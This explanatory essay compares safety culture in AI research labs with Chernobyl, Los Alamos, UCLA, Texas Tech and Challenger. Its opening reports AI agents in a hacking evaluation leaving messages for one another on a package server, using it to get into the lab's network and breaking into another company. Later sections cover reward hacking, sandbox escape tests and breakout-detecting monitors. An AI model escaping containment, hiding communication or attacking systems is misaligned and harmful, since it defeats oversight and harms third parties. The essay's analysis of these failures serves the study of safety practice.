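# Safety culture and informal norms in research groups building experimental AI systems

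## What safety culture means in a research group

Safety culture means the shared values and habits that determine how much weight a group gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals. The term comes from the nuclear industry, which adopted it after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and other hazardous industries have since taken it up. It now also applies to research groups that build experimental AI systems. These groups have written procedures, but their shared values and habits determine whether people follow a procedure when doing so would mean losing an experiment.

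On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI, a frontier lab (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability), raised an alert about a port sweep inside the company's research network, in which something was trying one network connection after another. Staff traced the activity to an evaluation of how well AI agents could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were leaving messages for one another on a server meant for software packages and using the same server to get into the network. According to the technical account OpenAI published that August, on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Heavy agent activity continued on the server for another week, until the server failed. By mid-July, agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described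 a series of warnings on which OpenAI had failed to act.

That advice may look worse in hindsight than it was. A test of hacking skill should produce suspicious traffic, and stopping one wastes machine time and loses a result that colleagues want. But the written rules were evidently unclear about who could stop what, because OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause or end such activity. When a rule is unclear, people go by what they think their colleagues and managers would want.

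### The definition that came out of Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether a turbine still spinning after losing its steam could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. Earlier attempts had failed (Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2016), and the plant had scheduled a fourth just before a planned shutdown. That summer the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), heard the Soviet account of the accident. The group's findings were published in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The group thought that people at the plant had considered the test purely electrical, with no bearing on the reactor, and so had paid little attention to its safety. It recommended proper review and approval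 of formal procedures, and a "nuclear safety culture" to supplement them.

The term "safety culture" caught on before anyone had defined it. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), a report by INSAG known as INSAG-4, defines it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which establishes that "as an overriding priority" safety issues at a nuclear plant get the attention their significance warrants. Its two components are a framework of policy, clear responsibilities, training and rewards, which management provides, and the response of staff at every level to that framework. INSAG stressed the response because it thought that applying good practices mechanically was not enough. It wanted people to ask what could go wrong before they begin, to stop and think when a problem arises, and to forgo shortcuts.

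INSAG's definition includes a judgement, because only a plant that puts safety first counts as having a safety culture. The panel could therefore later write that Soviet plants had lacked one. A neutral sense is more useful for studying real groups. Every group gives safety some weight, however small, so every group has a safety culture. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, from Britain's rail safety body, acknowledges that no universal definition exists and lists several, including "the way we do things around here". Icsi (2020), a French institute for industrial safety, comes close to the neutral sense when it refers to the importance people give safety in decisions and compromises. It also gives a practical reason to use the concept, which is that an investigator who looks at how the organisation rewards, punishes and informs people can find more ways to prevent the next accident than one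 who blames individuals.

Safety culture is easy to confuse with formal procedures, informal norms and safety climate. Suppose an alert arrives on a Friday evening. The group's safety culture shows in what its members do about it. The formal procedure is the written instruction, which might say that whoever is on call may end a run. An informal norm is an unwritten expectation about conduct, which people enforce by approval, ridicule, imitation or exclusion. In this group, it might be that nobody kills a colleague's run over what is probably a false alarm. Safety climate is what members say, when surveyed, about the priority safety has in their work, and people who follow that norm may still sincerely report that safety comes first.

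INSAG, the IAEA panel, saw that organisations could profess a safety culture without practising it. It expected them to read its description and reply, "But this is what we do already", so it attached pages of questions about conduct. These include whether staff follow procedures strictly even when quicker methods are available, what they would do if they saw someone reducing a safety margin, and whether co-workers look favourably on a person who fills in the log-book completely. The log-book question is about an informal norm, because a plant could have an excellent written policy on log-books and still get a poor answer.

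### Beneath the rulebook

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist, divided culture into three levels. Artefacts are what a visitor can observe, such as behaviour, rules, documents and routines. Espoused values are those the organisation professes. Underlying assumptions are what members take for granted and seldom put into words. nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes his advice to look for places where the artefacts and espoused values conflict, and then to work out what is driving the behaviour.

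Reviewing training environments, an early check on an AI experiment, is a good test of the method. A training environment is an automatically scored task that developers use to train a model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts the task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If the task has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. At Anthropic, the frontier lab that makes the Claude models, each environment has specific owners on staff who are responsible for fixing it. Automated tools check every environment before and during training runs, and human reviewers rule on the ones the tools flag.

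In Schein's terms, that machinery is an artefact. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the stated value, explaining that pacing the company's own work means making decisions that "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". There is also a conflict of the kind Schein recommends looking for, since Anthropic found that reviewers had in some cases dismissed flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training too long.

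Reviewers might behave this way if they assumed, perhaps without ever saying so, that an environment is sound until somebody proves it faulty. But they may have had too many environments to get through, since by the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing them faster than it could vet them. Or the tools may have raised so many false alarms that reviewers reasonably learned to discount the flags; Anthropic does intend to make the tools more precise. It would help to know whether reviewers dismissed more flags when a training run was waiting on their decision. Anthropic did make sacrifices for its stated value. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, flagged more than a tenth of the environments for faults, and reinstated those only after repair.

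### From sandbox to release

Frontier labs arrange the later checks differently, but the accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic agree on the main ones.

Before a risky run, engineers place the model in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep its actions away from other systems. The hard part is deciding on exceptions, because some experiments need software packages or web pages. OpenAI's restrictions varied by workload, based on how the company understood the threat at the time. It now allows research workloads live access to web pages only case by case, so someone still has to judge each request. Anthropic asks outside testers to verify before every cybersecurity evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and to have the model try to escape under close human supervision. The escape test should "ideally" take place inside a second sandbox and "ideally" run at length, so a tester with a deadline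 has to decide how closely to follow those recommendations.

During the run, automated monitors examine the model's reasoning and actions, and people decide which alerts need action. They use discretion both in setting the severity levels and in reading each alert. OpenAI has tried to reduce the discretion in reading alerts. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and the staff may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the run continued because nobody had made the case for stopping it. The new rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, though engineers, who may be tired, must still judge what counts as conclusive.

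Anthropic has gone further for its cybersecurity evaluations. When its classifier (a program that sorts conduct into permitted and forbidden) detects an attempt to break out, it blocks the action, ends the task and only then alerts a human. Stopping the task therefore doesn't depend on the courage of the person on call. Someone still has to judge how sensitive the classifier should be, but they can do so without time pressure.

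Staff and outside experts both evaluate models before release, and the outside experts may test a model with some safeguards switched off to see its full ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. A high score alone does not decide the matter, because the company's determination also "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. That discretion could be a loophole or good sense, depending on who does the judging. OpenAI has limited it by treating models as having reached the dangerous level when it could not rule out that they had.

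The last step is sign-off. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of safety leaders from across the company, assesses the model and its safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. A committee of the board oversees the process. If the company accepts the remaining risk, its framework commits it to recording why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning would no longer hold. METR, a research organisation, first proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve.

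### How research differs from running a power station

INSAG, an IAEA panel, wrote mainly for people who operate plants, whose daily work is mostly familiar. The panel thought a trained person answers the safety questions in routine tasks almost automatically. Novel tasks need more deliberate thought, new and unusual tasks with important safety content need written procedures, and special activities such as tests need a systematic independent examination.

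Research groups routinely do work that a power station would treat as a special activity. If every new experiment is examined independently, the examiners become a bottleneck or the examination becomes a formality. If only unusual experiments are examined, someone has to decide which ones are unusual, a judgement that power stations seldom have to make. In its short passage on research organisations, INSAG asks researchers to state the limits of their results and to watch for misuse. This gives little help because INSAG assumes that researchers supply data to a plant's operators, while a frontier lab both does the research and runs the hazardous machine.

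A research group's procedures also change from month to month. Between April and August 2026, Anthropic rebuilt its review of training environments, paused its cybersecurity evaluations and restarted them under new controls, and wrote new practices for outside testers. OpenAI imposed its strictest security on all work with its Astra models partway through that work, and left many jobs paused until engineers could move them. Each change may well be an improvement, but habits need repetition, and a researcher who is unsure which version of a rule applies will probably ask whoever sits nearby. Research groups therefore rely more on informal norms than a plant whose manual stays the same for years.

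Nobody fully understands the hazards of experimental AI systems. Engineers at Chernobyl did not know that inserting the control rods could briefly strengthen the reaction. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), staff at the Ignalina plant had discovered the effect in 1983, but the restrictions that should have followed were never introduced. AI groups can also fail to pass on what they know, and they can encounter hazards that nobody knew about. In its assessment of its own 2026 incidents, Anthropic reported that audits before release had given no warning of misalignment (conduct at odds with what the developers intended) as severe as the incidents revealed, and called the field "unsettled science". The person on call for an AI experiment may not have the kind of limit that a plant operator can check a reading against.

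The contrast has limits, since the test at Chernobyl was also an experiment. When the operators could not bring the reactor back up to the planned 700 megawatts, they went ahead at about 200, in a state that no procedure covered. The IAEA panel complained that they "did not stop and think, but on the spot they modified the test conditions".

### The charge of circularity

Critics of the concept say that "culture" can become a label for whatever preceded an accident. After any disaster, investigators who search for past lapses will find some, because every workplace has them. They will then call the lapses a poor safety culture and give that culture as the cause.

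INSAG's own history lends the critics some support. In 1986 the panel relied on a Soviet account that blamed the Chernobyl accident almost entirely on operators breaking rules. By 1992 much of that account had been discredited. The panel accepted that no rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts. The chief engineer had given the approval that regulations required for switching off the emergency cooling system. Normal procedure at low power called for disabling one of the automatic shutdowns that the operators were accused of disabling. The panel shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design, but it kept its finding of deficient safety culture and extended it from the plant to the whole Soviet system of design, operation and regulation. It even held that switching off the cooling system had not affected the accident but did show a poor safety culture.

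A defender can answer that the new evidence pointed the same way as the old. Designers had ignored warnings from earlier accidents, regulators had not enforced their own rules, and the operators really did improvise. This answer is fair and makes the finding more believable, but it is still hard to say what evidence would have led the panel to withdraw it. INSAG-4 also leaves room for circular reasoning in another way, because it says that a plant's safety performance reflects, in the long term, how effective its safety culture is. Anyone who measures the culture by the accident record cannot then use the culture to explain the accidents.

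Gathering the evidence before the accident, or at least without reference to it, avoids this problem. INSAG's questions about conduct allow this. An inspector can ask whether staff take the quicker method, and can get a bad answer even at a plant that has never had an accident. In an AI group, the inspector could count the alerts people dismissed, measure how long they spent on each, and ask what happened to the last person who stopped a run that turned out to be harmless. A claim about culture would then be about a particular norm and the decisions it changed, and it could turn out to be false.

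The advice of 27 June does not meet that standard by itself. Staff might have given it because they were careless about a clear rule or because the rule itself was unclear. One would have to see how the same staff had handled earlier alerts to tell which.

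## How written rules become laboratory practice

A safety rule passes through several people between the office that writes it and the researchers who should follow it. An inspector decides how firmly to state it, a professor or team leader decides whether to insist on it, and an experienced colleague shows newcomers how people really do the job. Any of them can change or drop the rule without the others noticing.

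Much of the thinking about how written rules become practice goes back to the sociologist Alvin Gouldner's *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954), a study of a gypsum plant and its mine. Gouldner classified the plant's rules by who supported them. Neither managers nor workers took "mock" rules seriously. For example, the insurers wanted a no-smoking rule, but people smoked until an inspector was due. *Patterns of Bureaucracy*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the book, explains that mock rules usually come from outside or above and mean nothing to the people they cover. Both sides supported "representative" rules, which included most of the plant's safety rules. One side forced "punishment-centred" rules on the other, as management did with its rules against absence.

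A rule could also change type. A new manager who replaced an easy-going one introduced closer supervision and formal discipline, and workers came to resent rules that everyone had previously ignored. The wording of a rule is therefore a poor guide to whether people will follow it.

Gouldner's scheme has two sides, but a university laboratory has at least three: the safety office, the professor, and the students and staff at the bench. When the safety office wants a rule that the professor doesn't care about, the student has to guess whose opinion counts, and it is usually the professor's.

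### Inspectors and professors

Safety was long a minor concern in most laboratories, at least compared with construction sites or chemical plants. According to *Good housekeeping*, a study of safety and order in scientific laboratories, this changed as research began to involve more exotic chemicals, organisms and radiation, and as governments regulated more kinds of work.

The new rules applied to people who were used to running their own laboratories. Huising and Silbey (2013), in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, call academic laboratories "intractable" places to govern. Faculty have high professional status, outsiders can't easily follow the work, and a university's policies connect only loosely with what its members do. Professors govern one side of a university collectively, while administrators run the other as a hierarchy. The safety officer belongs to the hierarchy and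 has no obvious way to give a professor orders.

One way to close the gap between written rules and practice is a management system, in which the organisation sets and applies its own detailed standards to fit the work. In *Governing the gap*, Huising and Silbey (2011) followed the creation of such a system for environment, health and safety through six years of ethnography (long first-hand observation of people at work). The gap still reopened, because daily work kept producing situations that nobody had foreseen.

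Some front-line managers kept the gap between rules and practice small through what Huising and Silbey call relational regulation. They talked openly about the gap, asked questions that went beyond their own job, pieced together people's different accounts, and worked out a practical accommodation. They aimed to keep the work within an acceptable range close to the specification. For example, if a rule requires a lid on every waste bottle but an instrument drips into one all day, such a manager would find out who needs the drip and what the lid is for, and might then fit a cap with a hole for the tube.

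The study was about compliance, so it doesn't show whether this prevents injuries. Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey (2023) note in *Rank Has Its Privileges* that there is little evidence on whether laboratory inspection systems achieve their purpose.

People's view of a rule also depends on how well they know the people who enforce it. Gray and Silbey's *Governing Inside the Organization* (2014) drew on observations from university research laboratories, long- and short-haul trucking, and a unionised Canadian factory that made steel and car parts. Staff saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, sometimes differing within the same organisation. According to The Regulatory Review's *How Do Industry Insiders View Regulations?* (2012), Silbey told a seminar that the response depended on how much contact people had with the officials responsible for compliance. A safety director who gets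 on well with the inspectors is therefore a poor guide to what a technician thinks of them. Gray and Silbey hypothesise that these views affect how likely people are to comply, but they did not measure the effect.

Contact with a university's own safety staff also seems to matter. *To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) compared two groups of professionals who oversaw compliance in university laboratories and had formal authority over the same researchers. One group kept the menial chores along with the expert tasks, and researchers complied with it willingly. The other contracted the chores out and met researchers mostly at annual inspections and training sessions. Researchers complained to management about this group, and it eventually lost its jurisdiction.

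The comparison covers only two groups, and they probably differed in other ways, such as the hazards they dealt with. But they advised the same clients, so the result can't simply mean that one had more obedient researchers. By extension, a safety team at a frontier lab that appears only at launch reviews would resemble the less successful group, while one that also repairs researchers' broken sandboxes would be better placed. This is a guess based on university laboratories, but it would be easy to test.

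### The demonstration at Los Alamos

A laboratory's leader is there all year, while safety staff only visit. Newcomers copy what the leader does and notice what the leader tolerates. Official reports on accidents in three American laboratories give unusually detailed evidence of how this happens.

Physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, needed to know how close a plutonium core was to a self-sustaining chain reaction. They surrounded it with material that reflects neutrons back into the metal, moving the pieces by hand while watching radiation counters. If a piece came too close, the core went critical and gave off a burst of radiation before anyone could react.

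*Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) describes a fatal accident in the format of a modern incident report. On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian received a fatal dose of radiation while stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium sphere. He was alone at night, completing an experiment from earlier in the day, as Malenfant describes elsewhere. The laboratory then prohibited anyone from carrying out a potentially hazardous experiment alone.

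On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin kept that rule. Seven other people were in or just outside the room. One of them, Alvin Graves, planned to do some experiments while Slotin was away and asked him to demonstrate the method. Slotin first said he didn't have the right materials, then remembered that some cores were there for other measurements and offered to do it "in about two minutes". Raemer Schreiber, who was making those measurements, joked that he would leave if it took two minutes and stay if it took half an hour.

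A few minutes into the demonstration, the upper shell of the reflector dropped. One edge had been resting on the tip of a screwdriver, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (2000). Schreiber turned, saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. Slotin flipped the shell off, which stopped the reaction, and died nine days later.

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971) lists the same cause for both accidents, "Hand stacking reflector". Daghlian had been working alone, and the rule that followed his death required a second person to be present. It did not change the hand method or require the second person to raise objections.

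Malenfant reproduces a memo that Schreiber wrote a week after the accident. Schreiber thought the group had nominally complied with the existing rules, because Slotin had monitors running and had provided wedges to stop the shell from falling, and the onlookers had agreed to the procedure by their silence. Schreiber counted himself among those who knew enough to protest but kept quiet because they trusted Slotin's ability and judgement. He had gone on with his own work, assuming that Slotin "knew how far he could go safely". The demonstration was meant to show a colleague the proper procedure, but the group had relied on its leader's reputation instead of a check.

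Malenfant was harsher than Schreiber, describing a hazardous experiment done on the spur of the moment by people who had become so used to the work that they no longer took its dangers seriously. He also faulted management for not imposing controls after the earlier accidents. Both men were biased. Malenfant was judging by standards from half a century later, and Schreiber was a participant with good reason to spread the responsibility. They agreed that the group had planned too little and that people with no part in the experiment should not have been there.

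Los Alamos had had another warning in an earlier series of experiments, when a block of enriched uranium fell through a ring of uranium hydride and two of the bursts were much larger than intended. Those experimenters had stood behind a wall of concrete blocks and released the uranium with a cord, so people at the laboratory already knew how to keep their distance from a dangerous assembly. After Slotin's accident, the deputy director suspended all assembly by hand until the laboratory had a facility for remote control.

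### Lab coats at UCLA

On 29 December 2008, Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research associate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was drawing tert-butyllithium from a bottle with a syringe. The plunger came out, and the liquid, which ignites on contact with air, spilled and set her clothes on fire. She was wearing a synthetic sweatshirt and no lab coat. She died eighteen days later.

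Baudendistel investigated the death for California's workplace safety agency and interviewed almost everyone who had handled the lab-coat rule. His *Investigation Report* (2009) presents an investigator's case, not a verdict. Prosecutors later charged Patrick Harran, the professor who ran the group, but the case ended in a 2014 agreement without a trial or conviction.

UCLA's safety manual required each professor to decide what protective clothing the work needed and to make sure that staff followed safe practices. The safety office, which was to assist, had about 20 inspectors for some 2,000 laboratories. Michael Wheatley, the safety officer for chemistry, had to inspect about 250 a year, or roughly one each working day.

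Wheatley inspected Harran's rooms on 30 October, two months before the fire, and reported that researchers must wear lab coats when handling hazardous materials. But Andrew Roberts, the graduate student who accompanied him, remembered being told that coats were at the researcher's discretion. Wheatley couldn't remember whether he had said so. When Baudendistel asked him about the status of the manual's advice on protective equipment, he answered, "It's all recommendation." Harran asked to postpone the corrections until his group moved to its permanent rooms. Wheatley agreed, and the fire happened before the group moved.

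Wheatley's superiors gave different accounts of what he could have done. James Gibson, who directed the safety office, said an inspector could close a laboratory over something serious, though he couldn't recall a case. William Peck, who managed the inspections, said the office had no authority to enforce its findings. If a professor ignored a report, the office usually issued another. In 2000 Peck counted the most common violations, including missing protective equipment, and published them in a newsletter for the chemists. He counted again about four years later and found the same problems. He thought the cause was cultural, since professors were hard to convince and "if the professors didn't enforce it, nobody did". In Gouldner's terms the lab-coat rule had become a mock rule, although inspectors still recorded violations of it.

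Harran maintained that he encouraged lab coats and had always seen Sangji in one, but members of his group remembered otherwise. Roberts said he went without a coat nearly every day, and that Harran saw this and said nothing. Since Harran came by several times a day, his silence would have been easy to take for permission. But Hui Ding, a postdoctoral researcher who had received safety training at Johns Hopkins, wore a coat every day although nobody had told him he had to. People bring habits from their last laboratory, and a leader who says nothing leaves both the good and the bad ones in place.

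The method for transferring the chemical had been passed down in much the same way. Harran first said that his group followed the manufacturer's bulletin, but later said that the bulletin was a general reference and that researchers passed their knowledge on to one another. Paul Hurley, who Harran said had trained Sangji, didn't believe he had ever read the bulletin. The manufacturer recommended using a needle one to two feet long, which lets the bottle stay clamped upright, and filling the syringe with nitrogen pressure. Sangji had a two-inch needle, so she had to tip the bottle, and she pulled the plunger by hand. She was drawing about 53 millilitres at a time into a 60-millilitre syringe, although accepted practice was to use a syringe with at least twice the volume being transferred. The reaction was three times the scale of her first one in October. Baudendistel noticed that many of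 her techniques matched Hurley's, so if she had learned them from him, she was closely following the procedure the laboratory actually used.

UCLA had other warnings. In November 2007, a researcher suffered burns when alcohol caught fire near a Bunsen burner, and Peck recalled that the professor in charge dismissed the incident as minor. About a week before Sangji's accident, a reaction vessel exploded on the floor below and drove glass into the face of a researcher who wasn't wearing safety goggles.

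The safety office knew that researchers in virtually all of UCLA's laboratories often went without coats, so the missing coat cannot explain why the fire broke out in this one. A coat might have reduced the burns, but an ordinary one might not have helped much, since the coat a colleague used to smother the flames also burned up. The errors with the syringe explain the spill better, and an inspector with a checklist was unlikely to catch them. Wheatley had never reviewed a laboratory's operating procedures before the accident.

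The Los Angeles Times' *State fines UCLA in fatal lab fire* reported that the state cited UCLA for four violations, including its failure to correct faults from the October inspection. The fine was $31,875, according to the Center for Public Integrity. UCLA then made its inspections more rigorous, handed out more fire-resistant coats and improved training in air-sensitive chemicals, the Los Angeles Times (2012) reported. But in October 2009 Gibson still called protective equipment "an ongoing struggle", and said that many researchers did not require their staff to use it when they thought the risk was small.

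### A spoken limit at Texas Tech

Two professors at Texas Tech University were supervising research on explosive compounds for the Department of Homeland Security. They believed they had told their students to make no more than 100 milligrams at a time, but nobody had written the limit down. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found no formal system to support it.

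On 7 January 2010 Preston Brown, a graduate student with about a year on the project, and a first-year student he was training made 10 grams of the compound, a hundred times the limit, so that one batch would cover all their tests. According to *Academic Lab Safety Under Examination* (2011), Brown put half the batch in a mortar, added hexane, believing the compound wouldn't explode when wet, and began breaking up the lumps with a pestle. It detonated in his hands. He was not wearing eye protection, and he lost three fingers and injured an eye.

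Spoken rules can help in new research because a supervisor can change a limit the same day they learn something new. But an inspector can't check a limit that exists only in conversation, and students who join later will hear it only if whoever trains them mentions it. One first-year student's training included a batch a hundred times too large.

Mary Beth Mulcahy, one of the CSB's investigators, rejected the idea that Brown was at fault. "If you take Preston out of the situation, it wouldn't matter," she said. Brown did make mistakes, as the article acknowledges, and a careful student might have worn goggles. But the CSB's case study, *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, emphasized the university's systemic deficiencies. Texas Tech had not always recorded earlier incidents or passed on their lessons, so even a careful student might not have learned from them.

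CSB closed its recommendation in June 2015 because Texas Tech had revised its chemical hygiene plan and added a training programme, according to the board's *Status Change Summary* (2015). A plan and a course are the easiest parts of a remedy to verify from a distance. It is harder to establish whether professors now ask students how much material is in the flask.

### When changing a rule makes sense

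In these accidents, people replaced a safer way of working with their own, and someone died or lost fingers. Such cases can make local adaptation look more dangerous than it is, because investigators don't write reports on laboratories where somebody changed an awkward procedure and nobody was hurt.

The ethnographers did observe ordinary days, and found that people had to change rules before they could use them. In *Governing the gap*, managers made accommodations to keep work close to the specification. *Coopting regulation*, a seventeen-month study of a bioscience laboratory, found that scientists also adapted safety regulations, blending them with their own expert practice and keeping control of their work. This probably helps a rule last, since the scientists come to regard it as part of doing the job well, but it also lets them decide which parts of the rule will last.

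Expertise alone doesn't make those decisions safe. Ding, the postdoctoral researcher who always wore his coat, generally followed the manufacturer's bulletin but preferred not to pressurise the bottle, because he thought too much pressure could be dangerous. His worry was sensible, but the nitrogen pressure pushes the plunger back as the syringe fills. Without it, somebody has to pull the plunger, which the manufacturer warned against because it causes leaks and gas bubbles. Ding may therefore have created one hazard by avoiding another. Someone who knew why the procedure called for pressure could have pointed this out if there had been any occasion to discuss it.

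The useful distinction is therefore whether somebody else has a chance to question a change. An inspector who hears that a group no longer pressurises its bottles can ask what it does about the plunger. In Harran's laboratory, the professor did not check what Hurley had taught, and the safety office did not read the group's procedures. At Texas Tech, apparently nobody discussed the limit and the batch size together. Unquestioned changes are also the most likely to accumulate, in the process that Diane Vaughan named the normalisation of deviance.

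Even the Los Alamos documents, prompted by two deaths, leave room for judgement. Malenfant recommended guidelines rather than rigorous procedures for assembly by hand, because unusual circumstances would call for deviations. He warned against rules that "become an end" in themselves. He also wanted every experiment to have at least two independent safety mechanisms, so that the operators' discretion would not be the last protection.

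Schreiber's memo has a more practical scheme. He proposed sending the plan for any new assembly to several responsible people, any of whom could veto it, and having an observer present to stop anything that looked hazardous. He also proposed moving people to other work as soon as they stopped being nervous. He wanted a detailed file of every assembly, partly as a guide for later ones and partly so that the laboratory could release assemblies with a safe record from the severe restrictions he expected.

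## How skipped procedures come to seem normal

Schreiber's proposal to move people to other work once they stopped being nervous addresses a problem that the sociologist Diane Vaughan later studied at NASA. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she described how a group can come to accept departures from its own standards, which she called the normalisation of deviance. She examined the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

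Two booster rockets helped lift the space shuttle. Each was made of steel segments stacked end to end, with pairs of rubber O-rings sealing the joints. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the seals in one joint of the right-hand booster had failed. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that hot gas was damaging the O-rings.

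The commission concluded that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Vaughan found that nobody had broken rules or taken a risk they understood to be deadly, according to Psych Safety's summary of her book. She disagreed with the popular story that the managers gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes her view that conduct outsiders see as deviant "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation".

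### How damage became acceptable

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings, because a layer of putty was supposed to keep it away. In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly under load when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the movement mattered, and the basic design did not change.

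Vaughan found that once the shuttle was flying, the same sequence kept recurring. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, officially reported it, reviewed the evidence, and officially accepted the risk. If the shuttle then flew and came back safely, the flight became evidence for the next review. People therefore began comparing new damage with the damage they had already accepted, rather than with the original expectation of no damage.

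The main entries below come from the Presidential Commission's history of the rings. Workers assembled the field joints at the launch site. The nozzle joints connected each booster's casing to its nozzle.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas ate 0.053 inches into a field-joint ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded a field-joint ring and a nozzle-joint ring | NASA accepted that some erosion might occur |
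| January 1985 | Gas got past the main ring in two field joints, and heat reached one backup ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable" but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A main ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; its backup lost 0.032 inches | Marshall imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for every later flight |
| October 1985 | Gas got past the main ring in two field joints | Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review for the next flight |

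After the February 1984 flight, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held pressure. This difference of about 5 per cent became the safety margin for a part that should not have been damaged.

On the April 1985 flight, a ring lost nearly twice as much material as the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the calculation assumed the ring had sealed, and this one never had. Before each launch, technicians checked the joints for leaks by pumping in air, but at 100 pounds per square inch the putty could hide a faulty ring. The remedy was to raise the pressure to 200, which would blow through the putty and expose the fault.

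This was sensible, but both organisations knew it had a drawback. Air blowing through the putty left holes, which directed jets of hot gas at the rings during ignition. The share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12 to 56 per cent after an earlier increase in pressure, and to 88 per cent after this one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the erosion analysis had failed for the nozzle joints, the one for the field joints was suspect too. But as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains, the shuttle kept returning, so the repairs seemed to work.

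The erosion in the field joints never got deeper than it had been in 1981, at least on the boosters that NASA recovered. But people at first accepted only a scorched main ring, and later accepted gas getting past that ring and heating the second one. Since December 1982 NASA had officially classed the main ring as a part with no dependable backup, because the joint's movement could leave the second ring loose, yet reviewers kept citing the second ring as a reason to fly.

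In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although a Thiokol team was still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, the engineer who had drafted the case for closing it, told the commission why: "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, staff at Marshall entered the problem as closed. Mulloy called this an error. Because of that entry, the final review never treated the rings as an open constraint.

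Before the Challenger disaster, engineers mostly followed the procedures for reviewing the shuttle's joint, even as they departed from their own expectations about it. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* reports that NASA followed every prescribed procedure, which is nearly right. However, NASA required Marshall to tell the managers of the whole shuttle programme about its launch constraint, and the commission found that those managers had not known of it. The same process can weaken a written safety rule, as it did with lab coats at UCLA.

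### The burden of proof changes sides

On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah learned that it might be about 26°F at launch the next morning. The coldest rings on any previous flight were at 53°F, in January 1985, and that flight left jet-black soot between them. Cold rubber is stiffer, so a cold ring takes longer to fill the gap as the joint opens. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal, and a ring at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds. A ring at 50°F had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes.

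That evening, in a conference call that participants later described to the Presidential Commission, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Somebody objected that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. When Boisjoly had to quantify his concern, he couldn't. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After about half an hour off the call, Thiokol returned and recommended launching.

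Lund explained afterwards that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready. This time, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. Boisjoly had the same impression. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, told Boisjoly that proving it was impossible, since some seals had survived. The evidence was ambiguous, so the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case, and under the usual arrangement the doubt would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

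Mason denied that the remarks from Marshall had much effect on his thinking, and both he and Lund remembered the discussion as rational and unemotional. Even if they were right, the burden of proof could still have shifted. NASA had accepted damaged rings on many successful flights, so anyone who wanted a delay had to explain why this flight was different.

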